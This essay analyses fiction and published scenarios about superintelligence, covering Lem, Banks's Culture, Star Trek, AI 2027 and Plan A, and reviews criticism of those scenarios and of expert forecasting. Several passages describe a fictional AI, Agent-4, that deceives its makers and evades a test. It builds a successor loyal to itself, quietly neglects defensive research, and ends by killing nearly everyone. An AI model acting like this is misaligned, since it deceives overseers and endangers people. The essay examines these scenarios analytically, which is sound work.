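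Lem's generals correctly judged what the machines could do but not what goals they would have. They had tried to build in obedience, as evolution builds urges into people. A professor in the story had warned that a sufficiently intelligent computer could come to question any principle it was given. An author makes the generals' mistake by assuming that a superintelligence will cure diseases or conquer the world because it can, without explaining why it would have that goal.

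### How writers get round the problem

Authors can spend more time on a problem than their characters do, an advantage that Vinge's argument leaves out. According to *Vinge law*, the novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. Authors can therefore depict a mind faster than their own more easily than a deeper one.

Yudkowsky lists three other ways to make a character seem smarter than its author. The author can plant the means of solving a problem in earlier chapters, give the character only problems it can solve, or decide that a brilliant-sounding plan works. A novelist can freely use all three, but in a forecast the last two introduce a bias, because real problems aren't chosen to be solvable and many brilliant-sounding plans fail.

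The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and it scrapped its draft and started over many times. It says it wasn't aiming for any particular ending. Rewriting gives the authors a chance to find better moves for Agent-4 than their first ideas. But they also judge whether each move would have worked, whereas Agent-4 would have had to find out by trying it.

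Other writers avoid showing the thinking at all. In *The Player of Games*, Banks has an empire choose its ruler through a very complex game, but he never works out the rules in detail. Readers learn who is winning from how the players react. Vinge went further and changed the laws of nature in his Zones of Thought novels, making superhuman intelligence impossible in some parts of the galaxy so that he could set human-sized adventures there. He told Lightspeed that this was a "magical assumption", invented to get round the limits that superintelligence puts on writers. In a later version of his essay, *Technological Singularity*, he says readers could classify space adventures by the trick each author uses to keep superhuman machines out of the plot.

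Lem's solution is a narrator who doesn't understand everything. A scientist who took part in the conversations with Golem XIV introduces its lectures, and explains that he left out most of what it said because some of it would be incomprehensible to anyone alive and some requires too much specialist knowledge. He can't predict how it will behave, and he and a colleague disagree about whether it is interested in people at all. Another piece in the same book, a sample from an imaginary encyclopedia, suggests why translation fails. Languages develop by shrinking long descriptions into single words, as "drive-in" replaces a sentence about serving people in their cars. This has happened so many times in Golem's language that one of its sentences would take about 135 years to say in ours.

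The frame is convincing partly because Lem has to specify so little in it. The lectures are harder to make convincing, because he has to write what Golem says. Lem admits on his website that Golem's opinions are mostly his own, magnified, and that he wanted Golem to go only slightly beyond the limits of human thought. The review *On Stanislaw Lem's Imaginary Magnitude* (2025) calls Golem "an awful windbag" and recommends reading it as an unreliable narrator. That reading makes the story better, but it also means that readers learn about a superhuman mind mainly from what the scientists say they can't follow.

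Banks took the opposite risk and let his Minds talk. In *The Hydrogen Sonata Forum* (2012), he remembers worrying that he had made them too central to *Excession*, and being surprised when it became a favourite with many readers. The Minds' conversations are quick and funny, but they read like those of very clever people, as Campbell would have expected. Banks is more convincing about who is in charge. Interviewed for *In conversation with David Conyers* (Conyers, 2011), he said a human captain giving orders to a ship's AI would be like a flea bossing a human about. Culture ships therefore have no captains, which lets Banks show that the Minds are superior without inventing a superhuman thought.

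### Two tests for readers

Readers can't check whether a fictional mind is superhuman, but they can notice when it falls short of human ability by missing an option that an ordinary reader can see. A superintelligence should not do this because, by the lower-bound argument, a mind that outperforms every expert can at least think of what one reader thinks of in a weekend.

Banks admitted failing this test once. In *Consider Phlebas*, a few unusually intuitive humans can sometimes out-guess the Minds. When a reader asked in SFX's *Interview Iain M Banks, Part Two* why these people had vanished from the later books, Banks called them one of his weaker inventions. He said it was silly to suppose that, after thousands of years of artificial intelligence, the AIs couldn't do this for themselves.

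*AI 2027* is harder to judge. Agent-4 does safety research itself, so it presumably knows about checks like the noise test that exposes it. But it may still have had no good way to beat that test, if working honestly would have meant giving up its own aims. A story can plausibly have a smart character pass up an obvious option if that option would have failed, or if the character lacked information that the reader has.

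An author might reply that the AI had reasons beyond our understanding. This is believable if the AI goes on to succeed, as Deep Blue did when it won at chess after making strange moves. A character that makes one baffling move after another and then loses is playing like a program that picks moves at random, even if the author calls it superintelligent.

The second test is whether the author uses "it is superintelligent" in place of a mechanism the plot needs. Yudkowsky can trust his friend to reach the airport, even if he doesn't know which route the friend will take, because many routes lead there. If the airport were on an island with no bridge, he would want to know that the friend had a boat. Likewise, an author can leave the method unspecified when many methods would work, but has to supply one when the story depends on a method existing.

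To apply this test, a reader imagines a large number of human experts in place of the superintelligence and checks whether the step still works. Agent-5's rise to power through lobbying passes easily, as the AI Futures Project itself points out. The last step of the race ending is less clear. In 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with engineered diseases that first spread unnoticed, and whether anyone could make such a disease is an open question in biology. The ending doesn't depend on the diseases, though, because by then the AIs control so many robots and weapons that they could probably win in other ways.

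The race ending does depend on Agent-4 building a successor that is loyal to it, and Agent-4's intelligence alone explains very little about how it could do so. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that an agent designing a smarter agent must approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will do. Agent-4 is then in much the same position as its own makers, who were also clever but failed to make it loyal to them. It may have a solution they lacked, such as understanding its own workings well enough to copy its goals exactly. An author who wants the race ending to be convincing should give more pages to how Agent-4 secures its successor's loyalty than to the diseases.

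## Do the Culture and other fictional utopias hold together?

Banks's Minds have designed their own successors for most of the Culture's history, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, yet they still look after trillions of people. Banks gives reasons for this and for much else about the Culture in his essay and the novels. Many of the Culture's critics accept its technology but doubt those reasons.

### How the Culture works

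The Culture's people have no money. They regard it as a clumsy form of rationing, and their factories can make more of almost everything than anyone asks for. Most of them live on Orbitals, artificial rings that orbit a star and measure about ten million kilometres around. Banks calculates that the matter in one Earth would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with twenty times Earth's surface and room for 50 billion people. The Culture's thirty trillion people would therefore fit on 600 Orbitals, made from less than half an Earth. His figure for the area is also right, since a ring that long and a thousand kilometres wide covers ten billion square kilometres, about twenty times Earth's surface. Banks concedes that no real material may be strong enough to build one.

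The Culture has manners instead of laws. Someone who behaves badly stops getting invited to parties, and a machine called a slap-drone follows a murderer for life to make sure he never kills again. Anyone can call a vote on anything, and everyone it affects, human or machine, has one vote. The Minds usually carry out the result.

### Why it might last

Banks thinks life in space favours this kind of society. On a planet, an army can surround rebels and starve them out. A space habitat has to be nearly self-sufficient, so its people can break away, and a government that destroys the habitat loses whatever it produced. Banks admits the Culture was most vulnerable while it was breaking away. He assumes that earlier rebels lost, but argues that governments would have to defeat every rebellion to prevent such a society from forming.

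If a government has a 90% chance of crushing each revolt, its chance of surviving twenty revolts is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. But this assumes that crushing one revolt doesn't make the next easier to crush. If each victory halves the rebels' chances, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has about an 81% chance of never losing. AI could give a government that kind of advantage. According to Norman's doctoral thesis on the novels, *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, the Minds can watch every part of the Culture's habitats at all times. A hostile government with the same powers might never lose a habitat. The Culture developed AI at around the time it moved into space, so its founders needed either to break away before their rulers could use AI this way or to have the AIs on their side.

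Once established, the Culture gives an ambitious person very little to seize. *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism* (Damnjanović, 2023) quotes an exchange from *The Player of Games* in which a foreign official asks whether he could buy a fleet of warships there. The hero, Gurgeh, replies that the ships are sentient and probably wouldn't obey him. Would-be tyrants mostly end up playing elaborate games in virtual reality. Some unfairness also corrects itself, because people can change sex at will. If one sex had a better life, more people would choose it and everybody would notice.

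The people in the Culture are also different from us. Norman quotes a 2008 answer to a reader in which Banks doubted that abundance alone would civilise us and expected that we would have to modify our genes. Critics who say that real people would never behave so well therefore partly agree with Banks.

### Why would the Minds keep people?

Banks writes that people on a Culture starship have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *Amputation of Destiny* suggested that the Minds might still gain by trading with people, because of comparative advantage. Another pointed out that the Minds could use the matter in people to make more Minds. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets a year, and a person can make one of either. Two Minds can then make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, while a Mind and a person can make only 501 widgets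 and 1,000 gadgets.

So the Minds must keep people because they want to. This would take very little of their resources, since 600 Orbitals use a tiny share of the material in a galaxy. But the only desires Banks says all Culture AIs share are to live, to experience, to understand and to enjoy existence. A Mind with only these desires might find people interesting without being fond of them. Banks adds that designers might be able to make AIs cooperative, and that the few Minds with bad characters can choose between redesign, a smaller role and exile. Those options work as long as most Minds are good and agree about which ones are not. Damnjanović ends by asking whether we can be sure what motivates the Minds. The Culture is consistent if they are benevolent, but Banks mostly assumes that they are.

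### Free citizens or pets?

*A Political History of the Future* (2018) describes the Culture as the freest society imaginable, yet one governed by AIs. A dispute in *Look to Windward* helps explain how both can be true. Bregan Latrey wants to run cable cars across a wilderness on Masaq' Orbital. The Mind, the AI in charge, refuses to build them but lends him the factories to do it himself. Opponents start undoing his work, but after a long series of votes, including votes on who may vote, Latrey finishes the line and promises not to build another elsewhere. Norman concludes that the Minds act as a state, but one so well hidden in the technology that people hardly notice it.

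Latrey has freedom from interference, because the Mind lets him do something it dislikes, but not freedom from domination, because he could not stop the Mind if it decided to interfere. Political philosophers distinguish these two kinds of freedom, and the Culture offers far more of the first. This is not a contradiction, but it fits awkwardly with Banks's politics. He argues that a planned economy needs ordinary people to take a constant and decisive part in setting its goals and designing its plans, and voting on cable cars hardly gives them that role.

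In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky objects that the Culture's Minds don't need the humans, "and yet the humans need to be needed." This objection would apply even if the Minds never interfered with anyone. He compares the Culture to C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children help the lion Aslan defeat a witch, although Aslan could have done it without them. He would prefer a future in which people gradually grow into Minds themselves, or one with a superintelligence that isn't conscious and leaves the important decisions to people. One commenter replied that the first person to become a Mind would make everyone else's efforts unnecessary, so gradual growth only delays the problem.

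A better reply is that people can value an achievement even if something else could do the same thing better. Chess players kept playing after computers beat them. Yudkowsky would answer that games have no lasting consequences. But Latrey's cable cars do, at least for the people who live near them. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for the largest decisions, such as what the civilisation should become, because nothing Latrey does affects them.

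### Why interfere abroad?

Banks agrees that people need to feel useful. In *Consider Phlebas*, this is the one desire that the Culture can't satisfy from within. It meets that desire through Contact, the section that deals with other civilisations and tries to improve them. Contact's covert branch, Special Circumstances, does the work that other citizens would rather not think about. In *The Player of Games*, it manipulates Gurgeh into helping to bring down an empire. Before the events of *Look to Windward*, a failed Culture intervention set off a civil war among the Chelgrians.

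The Culture's interventions don't contradict its abundance, because a society that lacks nothing material can still lack a purpose. Yudkowsky's more serious complaint is that rescuing people can't justify a way of life forever. Eventually nobody would need rescuing, and in the meantime the Minds could do the work better alone. The first problem is remote, because Banks's galaxy has tens of thousands of species that might one day travel in space. Banks partly concedes the second, saying that Contact lets people feel "vicariously useful" and that the average citizen rarely meets a Contact ship. Many people today take similar pride in a moon landing they had nothing to do with, but few would call it the purpose of their lives.

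*Why the Culture Wins* (Heath, 2017) explains the Culture's interventions without relying on anyone's good intentions. Heath argues that cultures used to spread mainly by helping societies feed, govern and defend themselves. Once technology does these things equally well for every society, cultures compete only on how well they spread, like chain letters. Contact reshapes other societies to resemble the Culture, so it works as the Culture's means of reproduction. Heath's argument can also explain why the pleasure-loving Culture outlasted the Idirans, a religious empire, in a war with more than 850 billion casualties. For the Culture's people, defeat would have destroyed the belief that gave their lives meaning.

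Banks had already denied part of this in his essay, where he says Contact doesn't aim to turn other civilisations into miniature Cultures. Heath expects such denials, because he thinks the Culture spreads better when its people sincerely believe they are just doing the right thing. He may be right about how the Culture spreads, but it doesn't follow that it has no purpose besides spreading, as he also claims. We exist because our ancestors reproduced, yet we want many things besides children.

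A reader commenting on Heath's essay argued that this kind of competition would destroy the Culture, because groups that have more children would take over. By custom, each citizen gives birth to one child, which would keep the population steady, since anyone can become a woman. If a million people had two each instead, their numbers would double every generation and match the Culture's thirty trillion after about 25 generations. At one generation a century, that would take 2,500 years, and the Culture is about nine thousand years old. Another reader replied that the group would take over only if its children kept the custom of having two instead of adopting everyone else's. Children in the Culture seem likely to drop the custom, because the alternatives are so attractive, but the Amish have kept their large families in the middle of modern America. Banks says that the population grows slowly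 but doesn't explain what keeps such groups small.

### The concert tickets

Diamonds are worthless in the Culture because anyone can have one. In Banks's novella *The State of the Art*, a crew member named Li visits Earth in 1977 and demands payment for his work. The ship makes him a flawless diamond the size of his fist, but he soon loses interest in it.

Concert seats, however, can be scarce. In *Look to Windward*, the composer Ziller is about to premiere a symphony on Masaq' Orbital, and more people want to attend than the venue can hold. JLW (2016) discusses the episode in a doctoral thesis and quotes the passage. To get tickets, people invite guests they can't stand to dinner and even agree to go camping with them. Some trade sex or agree to a pregnancy. Eventually they trade promises of future favours, in "a form of liquidity regarding future considerations that sounds remarkably like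 money".

People in the Culture need something like money because barter is inconvenient. Someone with a spare ticket may not want to go camping with you, but may accept a promise that they can trade to someone else. *Dear Iain Banks 2* (2024) calls money a more civilised way to share out scarce things than force, connections or tradition. A lottery would be fairer, but the winners could still sell their tickets.

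The episode is probably better evidence that some things stay scarce when goods are abundant than that Banks never fully got rid of money, which is JLW's reading. The Minds could copy the music perfectly, but they couldn't fit everyone into the hall on the night of the concert. They also can't make more of a particular person's company or give everyone the highest status. Norman notes that Culture citizens admire famous artists less than members of Contact, and that Banks calls Special Circumstances an elite in a society that hates elitism. Latrey's wilderness was scarce too, because it could not have cable cars and remain untouched.

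This harms the Culture less than it would harm a society like ours. Someone who collects a thousand favours can get into a concert, but can't use them to deprive anyone of food or a home. The tickets also become worthless after the performance, so the advantage is hard to pass on to heirs.

### Star Trek and *Deep Utopia*

The United Federation of Planets, the main society in *Star Trek*, also largely does without money. Its replicators make food and most goods on demand. In *Trekonomics* (2016), Manu Saadia argues that replicators alone don't explain this, because the Ferengi, a species of traders, have them too and charge for everything. The Federation's people chose to share what the machines make and compete for reputation instead of wealth.

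Critics ask how the Federation allocates what a replicator can't make. Captain Picard's family has a vineyard in France, and viewers never learn why they have it and not someone else. Reputation can motivate people to work, but it doesn't determine who gets the vineyard. In an episode of *Deep Space Nine*, Jake Sisko wants an antique baseball card for his father, has no money to bid for it, and trades favours around the space station to get it. This is the same problem as Banks's concert, on a smaller scale.

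The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about Yudkowsky's problem of having nothing useful to do. Bostrom imagines machines so capable that even private efforts become unnecessary. A pill keeps you as fit as exercise would, and a robot raises your children better than you could. He suggests that some purposes would survive because they require a particular person, as when a friend wants you to do something by your own effort.

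Banks's character Gurgeh owns a rusting cannon that a former lover made when she took up metal casting. A Mind could copy it exactly, but Norman thinks the copy would not be enough for Gurgeh. So people in the Culture can need one another even if no Mind needs them. This partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint, though the Minds still make the largest decisions.

### What a flaw in a utopia proves

Sometimes the author has just made a mistake. An Orbital ten million kilometres around has to turn about once every 22 hours to imitate Earth's gravity, but Banks says that its day is slightly longer than 24. Making the ring about a fifth larger would fix this, and no plot depends on the error.

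A critic can also argue that the society itself is impossible. Heath says this of Frank Herbert's *Dune*, in which noble families rule a galaxy and fight with energy weapons. He argues that a feudal society couldn't make such weapons, and that they would undermine feudalism. This is a claim about how real societies work, so an author can answer it by changing the circumstances in the story. Herbert partly does so with personal shields that stop fast projectiles, which is why his soldiers still fight with blades.

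Most objections to the Culture concern things Banks left out. He says the story of how it formed is too complicated to tell in his essay. He also took a long time to explain why such advanced civilisations don't become something greater. In the later novels, many civilisations "sublime", or leave for higher dimensions, but the Culture prefers to stay. One reader of *Amputation of Destiny* found this explanation so weak that it spoiled the earlier books. Another thought it made sense of the Culture's people, since anyone who disagreed with staying would already have left.

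The novels are also a biased sample of life in the Culture. The New Atlantis quotes Banks calling the Culture his "secular heaven", but notes that some of his characters seek unpredictability and drama. Novelists need such characters because contented people make dull plots, so these characters' restlessness is poor evidence that most of the Culture's thirty trillion people are unhappy.

These omissions matter more when someone treats the Culture as a goal. Damnjanović reports that Elon Musk has called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described. Anyone who wants to build such a society has to explain how its first powerful AIs would come to care about people, and why the AIs designed by those first AIs would care too.

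## What has adversarial criticism of published scenarios found?

Critics of the Culture mostly had to guess how Banks would have answered them, but the AI Futures Project argues back, often within days. That makes its two scenarios useful cases for seeing what criticism can achieve. Red-teaming means assigning or inviting people to find ways a scenario or plan fails.

### Ways to attack a scenario

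The simplest method is to change one fact and work out the consequences. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American competitors. If it were only one month ahead, its closest rival would have nearly the same AI and strong reason to warn the government about OpenBrain's AI.

In a premortem, everyone involved assumes that the plan has failed and writes down why before hearing the others' answers. For Plan A, the prompt might be "It is 2036 and the treaty has collapsed. What happened?" People who hesitate to criticise a colleague's plan often find this exercise easier, because they no longer have to argue that the plan could fail.

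Checking citations is slower but needs little expertise. The critic opens each link and compares the source with the sentence it is meant to support. In a tabletop exercise, each player takes a role and pursues its interests. Players of Intelligence Rising, which dates from 2018, act for the United States, China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu in a race to develop AI. Games like this can reveal moves that an author missed, as the Japanese rehearsal for Midway did. They are less useful for testing claims about the technology, because the organisers' rules largely determine how research progresses.

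Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues (2025) write in *The AI 2027 Report* that they ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people before publishing *AI 2027*. They also planned prizes for alternative scenarios. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that AGI is near, read a draft and, by Kokotajlo's account, liked it. After publication, Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, praised the attempt to stir people into action but called the result "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He argued that it was persuasive because of its storytelling technique rather than its forecasting. The long list of reviewers shows that the team heard objections, though some reviewers may have remained unsatisfied.

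Plan A had critical early readers too. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Richard Ngo helped to improve it and still disagreed with parts of the result. He wanted the authors to remove every date, so that readers would not fixate on 2040, and to have people hand over control to AIs more slowly. He also found it hard to tell which parts were goals and which were there for realism. The authors kept the dates but wrote a supplement that separates the goals from the predictions. Andy Masley, another early reader, had no firm view on the plan's assumptions but was surprised at how hard it was to find flaws in what followed from them. His reaction is evidence that the plan is internally consistent, but it is little help in judging whether the assumptions are true.

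### Do the defenders stand still?

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Consensus-1, the AI that by then controls the world, infects almost everyone with diseases and then triggers them with a chemical spray. In *My response to AI 2027*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) accepts the scenario's technology for the sake of argument and asks why only the attacker benefits from it. He points out that researchers in the same story have cured cancer and ageing by 2029, and that medicine that good should make people much harder to infect.

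He suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, rapid testing and quarantine threefold, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

If each person with measles would otherwise infect 15 others, all three measures together cut that to about 0.83, and the outbreak dies out. If the tests miss the disease, the total reduction is only sixfold, each person infects 2.5 others, and the epidemic grows. Buterin's defence therefore depends heavily on sensors that can recognise genetic sequences nobody has seen before. He expects these to be common by then, because he thinks an economy that can cover the prairies with factories could also install sensors.

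He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Software developers could use superhuman bug-finders to remove flaws before releasing their code. A person facing a superhuman persuader could get advice from a slightly weaker AI. The argument about persuasion matters least to the story, since Alexander writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that assuming superhuman persuasion is impossible wouldn't change the scenario much.

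In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replied that the only ones left to build the defences are AIs that don't want them to work. He imagines that the leading companies absorb or crush their rivals during 2028, so the medicines of 2029 come from misaligned AIs, which can leave out whatever would stop them. He acknowledged that the race ending doesn't really discuss such a merger, so his reply fills the gap Buterin found by adding an event to the scenario.

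The repair depends on how far ahead the leader is. Kokotajlo fears that an aligned AI six months behind would lose, and said he would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the frontier during the intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reported that the top American companies were zero to two months apart. This supports Buterin's argument, although the gap could widen once AIs do most of the research. At least one of the companies would also need an aligned AI, and Kokotajlo expects that making one would delay a company by more than three months. Tom Davidson replied that installing physical defences takes years in any case, so a six-month lag might not matter.

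Davidson also doubted that the AIs could neglect defensive research without getting caught, because human experts could list the 50 best ideas and compare them with the AI's list. Kokotajlo replied that if experts listed the best ways for OpenAI to prevent a concentration of power, OpenAI would not be doing the top ten, yet few people would conclude that it was evil. Similarly, he argued, an AI could fund many impressive defensive projects and leave out the ones that mattered.

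Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be messier than the AI's clean victory in the scenario, which he blamed partly on pressure to keep the text short. But he argued that surviving the diseases might not save anyone, and that France could protect its power grid from every hacker and still lose to robot armies built in America and China. Buterin would presumably reply that a fair chance of failure might deter an AI from attacking if its position is already secure. This is his best argument against the ending, though it works only if the AI can get most of what it wants without attacking.

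Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a roughly five-page scenario in which the defence succeeds, and predicted that he would struggle to say who builds the defensive AIs in time. A reader, shanzson, took up the challenge instead in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*.

### Do the sources support the claims?

Another critic followed a link in *AI 2027*. In the scenario, OpenBrain makes large gains in early 2027 from iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). Amplification means giving a model more time, or more copies of itself, so that it finds better answers. Distillation means training a new model to reach such answers quickly. The company then repeats both steps with the new model. *AI 2027* says that self-improvement for general intelligence had already had "minor successes", and links to *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. That paper tested a version of the method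 on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points, and left a convincing demonstration on real-world tasks to future work.

The critic called this misrepresentation, which is too strong. Five solved toy problems are minor successes, and *AI 2027* adds that early versions of IDA worked on tasks with clear answers, such as maths and coding. But the words "general intelligence" claim too much for the paper. The more serious gap is in the next step, where the story's models become good enough at judging subjective work for IDA to succeed there too. The paper offers no evidence for this step. One commenter defended the authors by saying that nobody in 2025 could cite a paper from 2027. That's true, but it means readers should treat the step as the authors' own judgement, which a link to an older paper can obscure.

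The critic also claimed that every relevant citation had the same kind of fault, but one example can't establish that. Checking twenty links chosen at random would give a much better estimate of how common the fault is, and would probably take a day or two.

### Do too many things have to go right?

A third critic, writing in August 2025, thought that almost every important detail of *AI 2027* was wrong. He argued that many separate things had to happen as the authors expected, and that if any of them happened differently or more slowly, the later events became fantastically unlikely. Adding details makes a complete story less likely, but it counts against the ending only if the ending needs those details. For example, OpenBrain's committee could vote 7–3 instead of 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 without changing anything else in the story.

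His line-by-line reading also missed part of the text. Where *AI 2027* has the AIs of mid-2025 working "more like employees", he complained that the scenario didn't acknowledge how unreliable such systems were. The same passage describes them as "in practice unreliable" and mentions people sharing stories of bungled tasks. He also suspected that the scenario was a pitch to OpenAI's investors. It would be an unusual pitch, since Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety concerns and the fictional company's AI kills nearly everyone in one of the two endings. Even if he were right about the motive, that wouldn't show which step in the story fails.

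In his comments on Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo said he wished he had stressed the uncertainty of the dates more often and regretted rejecting a colleague's suggestion to call the scenario "AI 2028".

### Criticising a plan that nobody proposed

Séb Krier, who leads AGI policy development at Google DeepMind, raised nine objections to Plan A in July 2026. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes them at length. Several are about things the plan doesn't contain, so Krier could be right about these without weakening it. He writes that pausing AI at GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would have left us far worse off. That may be true, but in Plan A the pause comes only when AIs roughly match the best human experts. He also says the authors treat the lack of a central planner for AI as a fundamental problem with the world today, but in context they list it as a constraint the plan has to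 work within. He accuses them of favouring "de facto" nationalisation, although AI companies stay private under the plan.

The AI Futures Project overstated its case too. One reader counted 16 quotations under the heading "False Representations" and thought some were ordinary disagreements. An author maintained that all were misleading to some degree. The reader's view is more convincing. Krier wrote, for example, that an elite would decide which research is permissible, cap computing power and robots, and create scarcity from which the state profits. His tone is hostile, but in Plan A regulators ban some research, the treaty caps chips and robots, and governments sell the permits. The authors reply that the public could see the regulators' evidence. That might make the regulators behave better, but they would still have the powers Krier describes.

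Krier also complains that the plan fixes too much in advance. The authors answer that "the exact opposite is true", because a slowdown gives everyone ten more years to experiment. Both could be right, since making companies publish their research is a drastic change to impose at the start but might still leave more room for trial and error afterwards.

His most serious objection is that the inspection system would catch countries that break the deal but do little to stop a government from abusing its new powers. The authors reply that an American president can already take over a company under emergency law or block its exports, and that monitoring would show the public what the government can see anyway. In the comments, however, one of them accepted that Plan A involves governments more than the present system does, and wrote that this is "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects their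 involvement to go badly.

The same author thinks nearly all the disagreement stems from different views on whether superintelligence is possible. Buterin took a similar view in 2026, in remarks that thezvi quotes. Opposing Plan A makes sense to him if AI stays an ordinary technology, but not if superintelligence could arrive by 2030. Since he doesn't know which is true, he suggests that both sides agree now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. This is sensible, but it wouldn't settle the whole dispute. Another commenter on the Krier exchange pointed out that someone can expect superintelligence and still expect people to pay extra for things made by humans.

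### How the predictions turned out

The AI Futures Project graded its forecasts for 2025 in February 2026. Some of the results were:

| Forecast | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
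| Leader's advantage over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The best SWE-bench score had been 72%, so the authors had forecast a rise of 13 points, but it rose by only 2.5. Overall, they judged that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but 7 of them concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead. The result also depends on which forecast is used for comparison. The length of coding tasks AIs could complete grew at 104% of the pace in the 2025 timelines model, but only 66% of the pace in the mistaken graph that the authors had shared.

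By August 2026, the estimate had risen to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the group had dropped its older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and this may explain part of the rise. The group was also assessing its own predictions. Naam's comparison of the story's AIs with real ones is less favorable.

The *AI 2027* team thinks its account of early 2026, which centred on AI taking over coding, was accurate, but its account of the middle of the year was not. In the story, China merges its AI projects and makes acquiring chips a priority, and the team had seen no sign of either. Its largest error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI, though the team suspects it chose a poor survey to measure this. Krier had complained that the community around *AI 2027* was selective in judging its record on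 politics. The errors about China and public attention partly support him, and they matter more for Plan A, which relies on political forecasts throughout.

The critic who thought too many things had to go right for the scenario to happen has a mixed record. He doubted that OpenAI's models would help it do research significantly faster than its competitors, and the companies stayed close together. But he also questioned whether systems like those of 2025 could ever do much work on their own, and METR's evidence that AI is speeding up AI research suggests he was too sceptical.

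### Repair or refutation?

He could have made a stronger case by naming one thing that had to go right and explaining what would happen if it didn't. He could have chosen the claim that AIs can speed up research enormously with little extra computing power for experiments. Alexander explains in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants but no extra computing power. Most said they would be somewhat faster, and the team expects such gains to compound until superintelligence arrives in about a year.

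A criticism would refute the race ending if it showed that the gains were too small and that the same progress would take ten years. According to Alexander, the best freely available AIs are only a year or two behind the leaders. In the story, they are too weak to stop a takeover because the intelligence explosion is over before they catch up. Over ten years, they would stay close behind, and Buterin's defenders could use them to defend themselves, so the ending would need a different plot.

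Other criticisms can be met by adjusting the scenario. During the Second World War, Ford's Willow Run factory was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government asked for the plant. In *AI 2027*, superintelligent AIs manage a comparable conversion of industry in one year, and Alexander himself is sceptical of that pace. But if the conversion took three years, the AIs could wait two more years before acting against people, as long as nobody caught them in the meantime.

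Authors can misjudge which assumptions their scenario depends on. In the comments on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of its authors says that the plan does not depend on total research transparency and could work with looser rules. Inspectors could indeed still count chips if companies kept their methods secret. But the authors' replies to Krier rely on published research to let outsiders learn from experiments, keep regulators honest, and stop a few companies or officials from gaining too much power. Without it, they would need new answers to all three objections.

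## Who is qualified to review a scenario of the far future?

Nobody who reviewed *AI 2027* or Plan A had ever seen a world with AGI, so it isn't obvious how much weight to give an expert's approval of such a scenario. By contrast, a doctor who checks a colleague's diagnosis has usually seen hundreds of similar patients and learned what happened to them.

### When to trust an expert

The psychologist Gary Klein admired expert intuition and Daniel Kahneman distrusted it, but in 2009 they agreed on two conditions for relying on it. The expert's environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the expert must have had long practice in it with clear feedback. Fire commanders and intensive-care nurses often meet both conditions. People who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts usually don't, even when they feel confident.

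Over about twenty years, Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did hardly better than well-informed amateurs, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that a trend would continue. Those who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one. Tetlock later found a small group, whom he called superforecasters, who did consistently well, but mostly on questions whose answers were known within a year or so.

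A post-AGI scenario meets neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. AGI could break the regularities that experts have learned, and feedback on whether a world was plausible may take decades. Feedback on contradictions can come much faster, because a reviewer who finds one can show it to the author the same day, and both can check it. People can therefore become good at finding contradictions even in worlds that nobody has seen.

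### What AI researchers predicted

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. They asked some about tasks and others about occupations:

| When could machines do this better and more cheaply than people? | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
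|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and both excluded work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

The 69-year gap is a failure of consistency. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do everything a surgeon does. The chance that machines can do all occupations by a given year must therefore be at least as high as the chance that they can do all tasks:

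P(all occupations by year t) ≥ P(all tasks by year t)

The survey breaks this rule because it gives a 50% chance for tasks by 2047 but not for occupations until 2116. A scenario with the same flaw would have machines that could do every task in 2047 but couldn't replace surgeons until 2116.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, which also appeared in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to become automatable, most often choosing one in computing or mathematics. Some may also have been thinking about adoption, despite the instructions. Individual researchers may not have contradicted themselves, but large random groups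 should hold similar views, so the wording probably moved the answers by decades.

A smaller change of wording also affected when researchers expected machines that could do every task. Those asked for the year in which the chance of such machines would reach 50% put them 17 years away, while those asked for the chance in particular years put them 34 years away.

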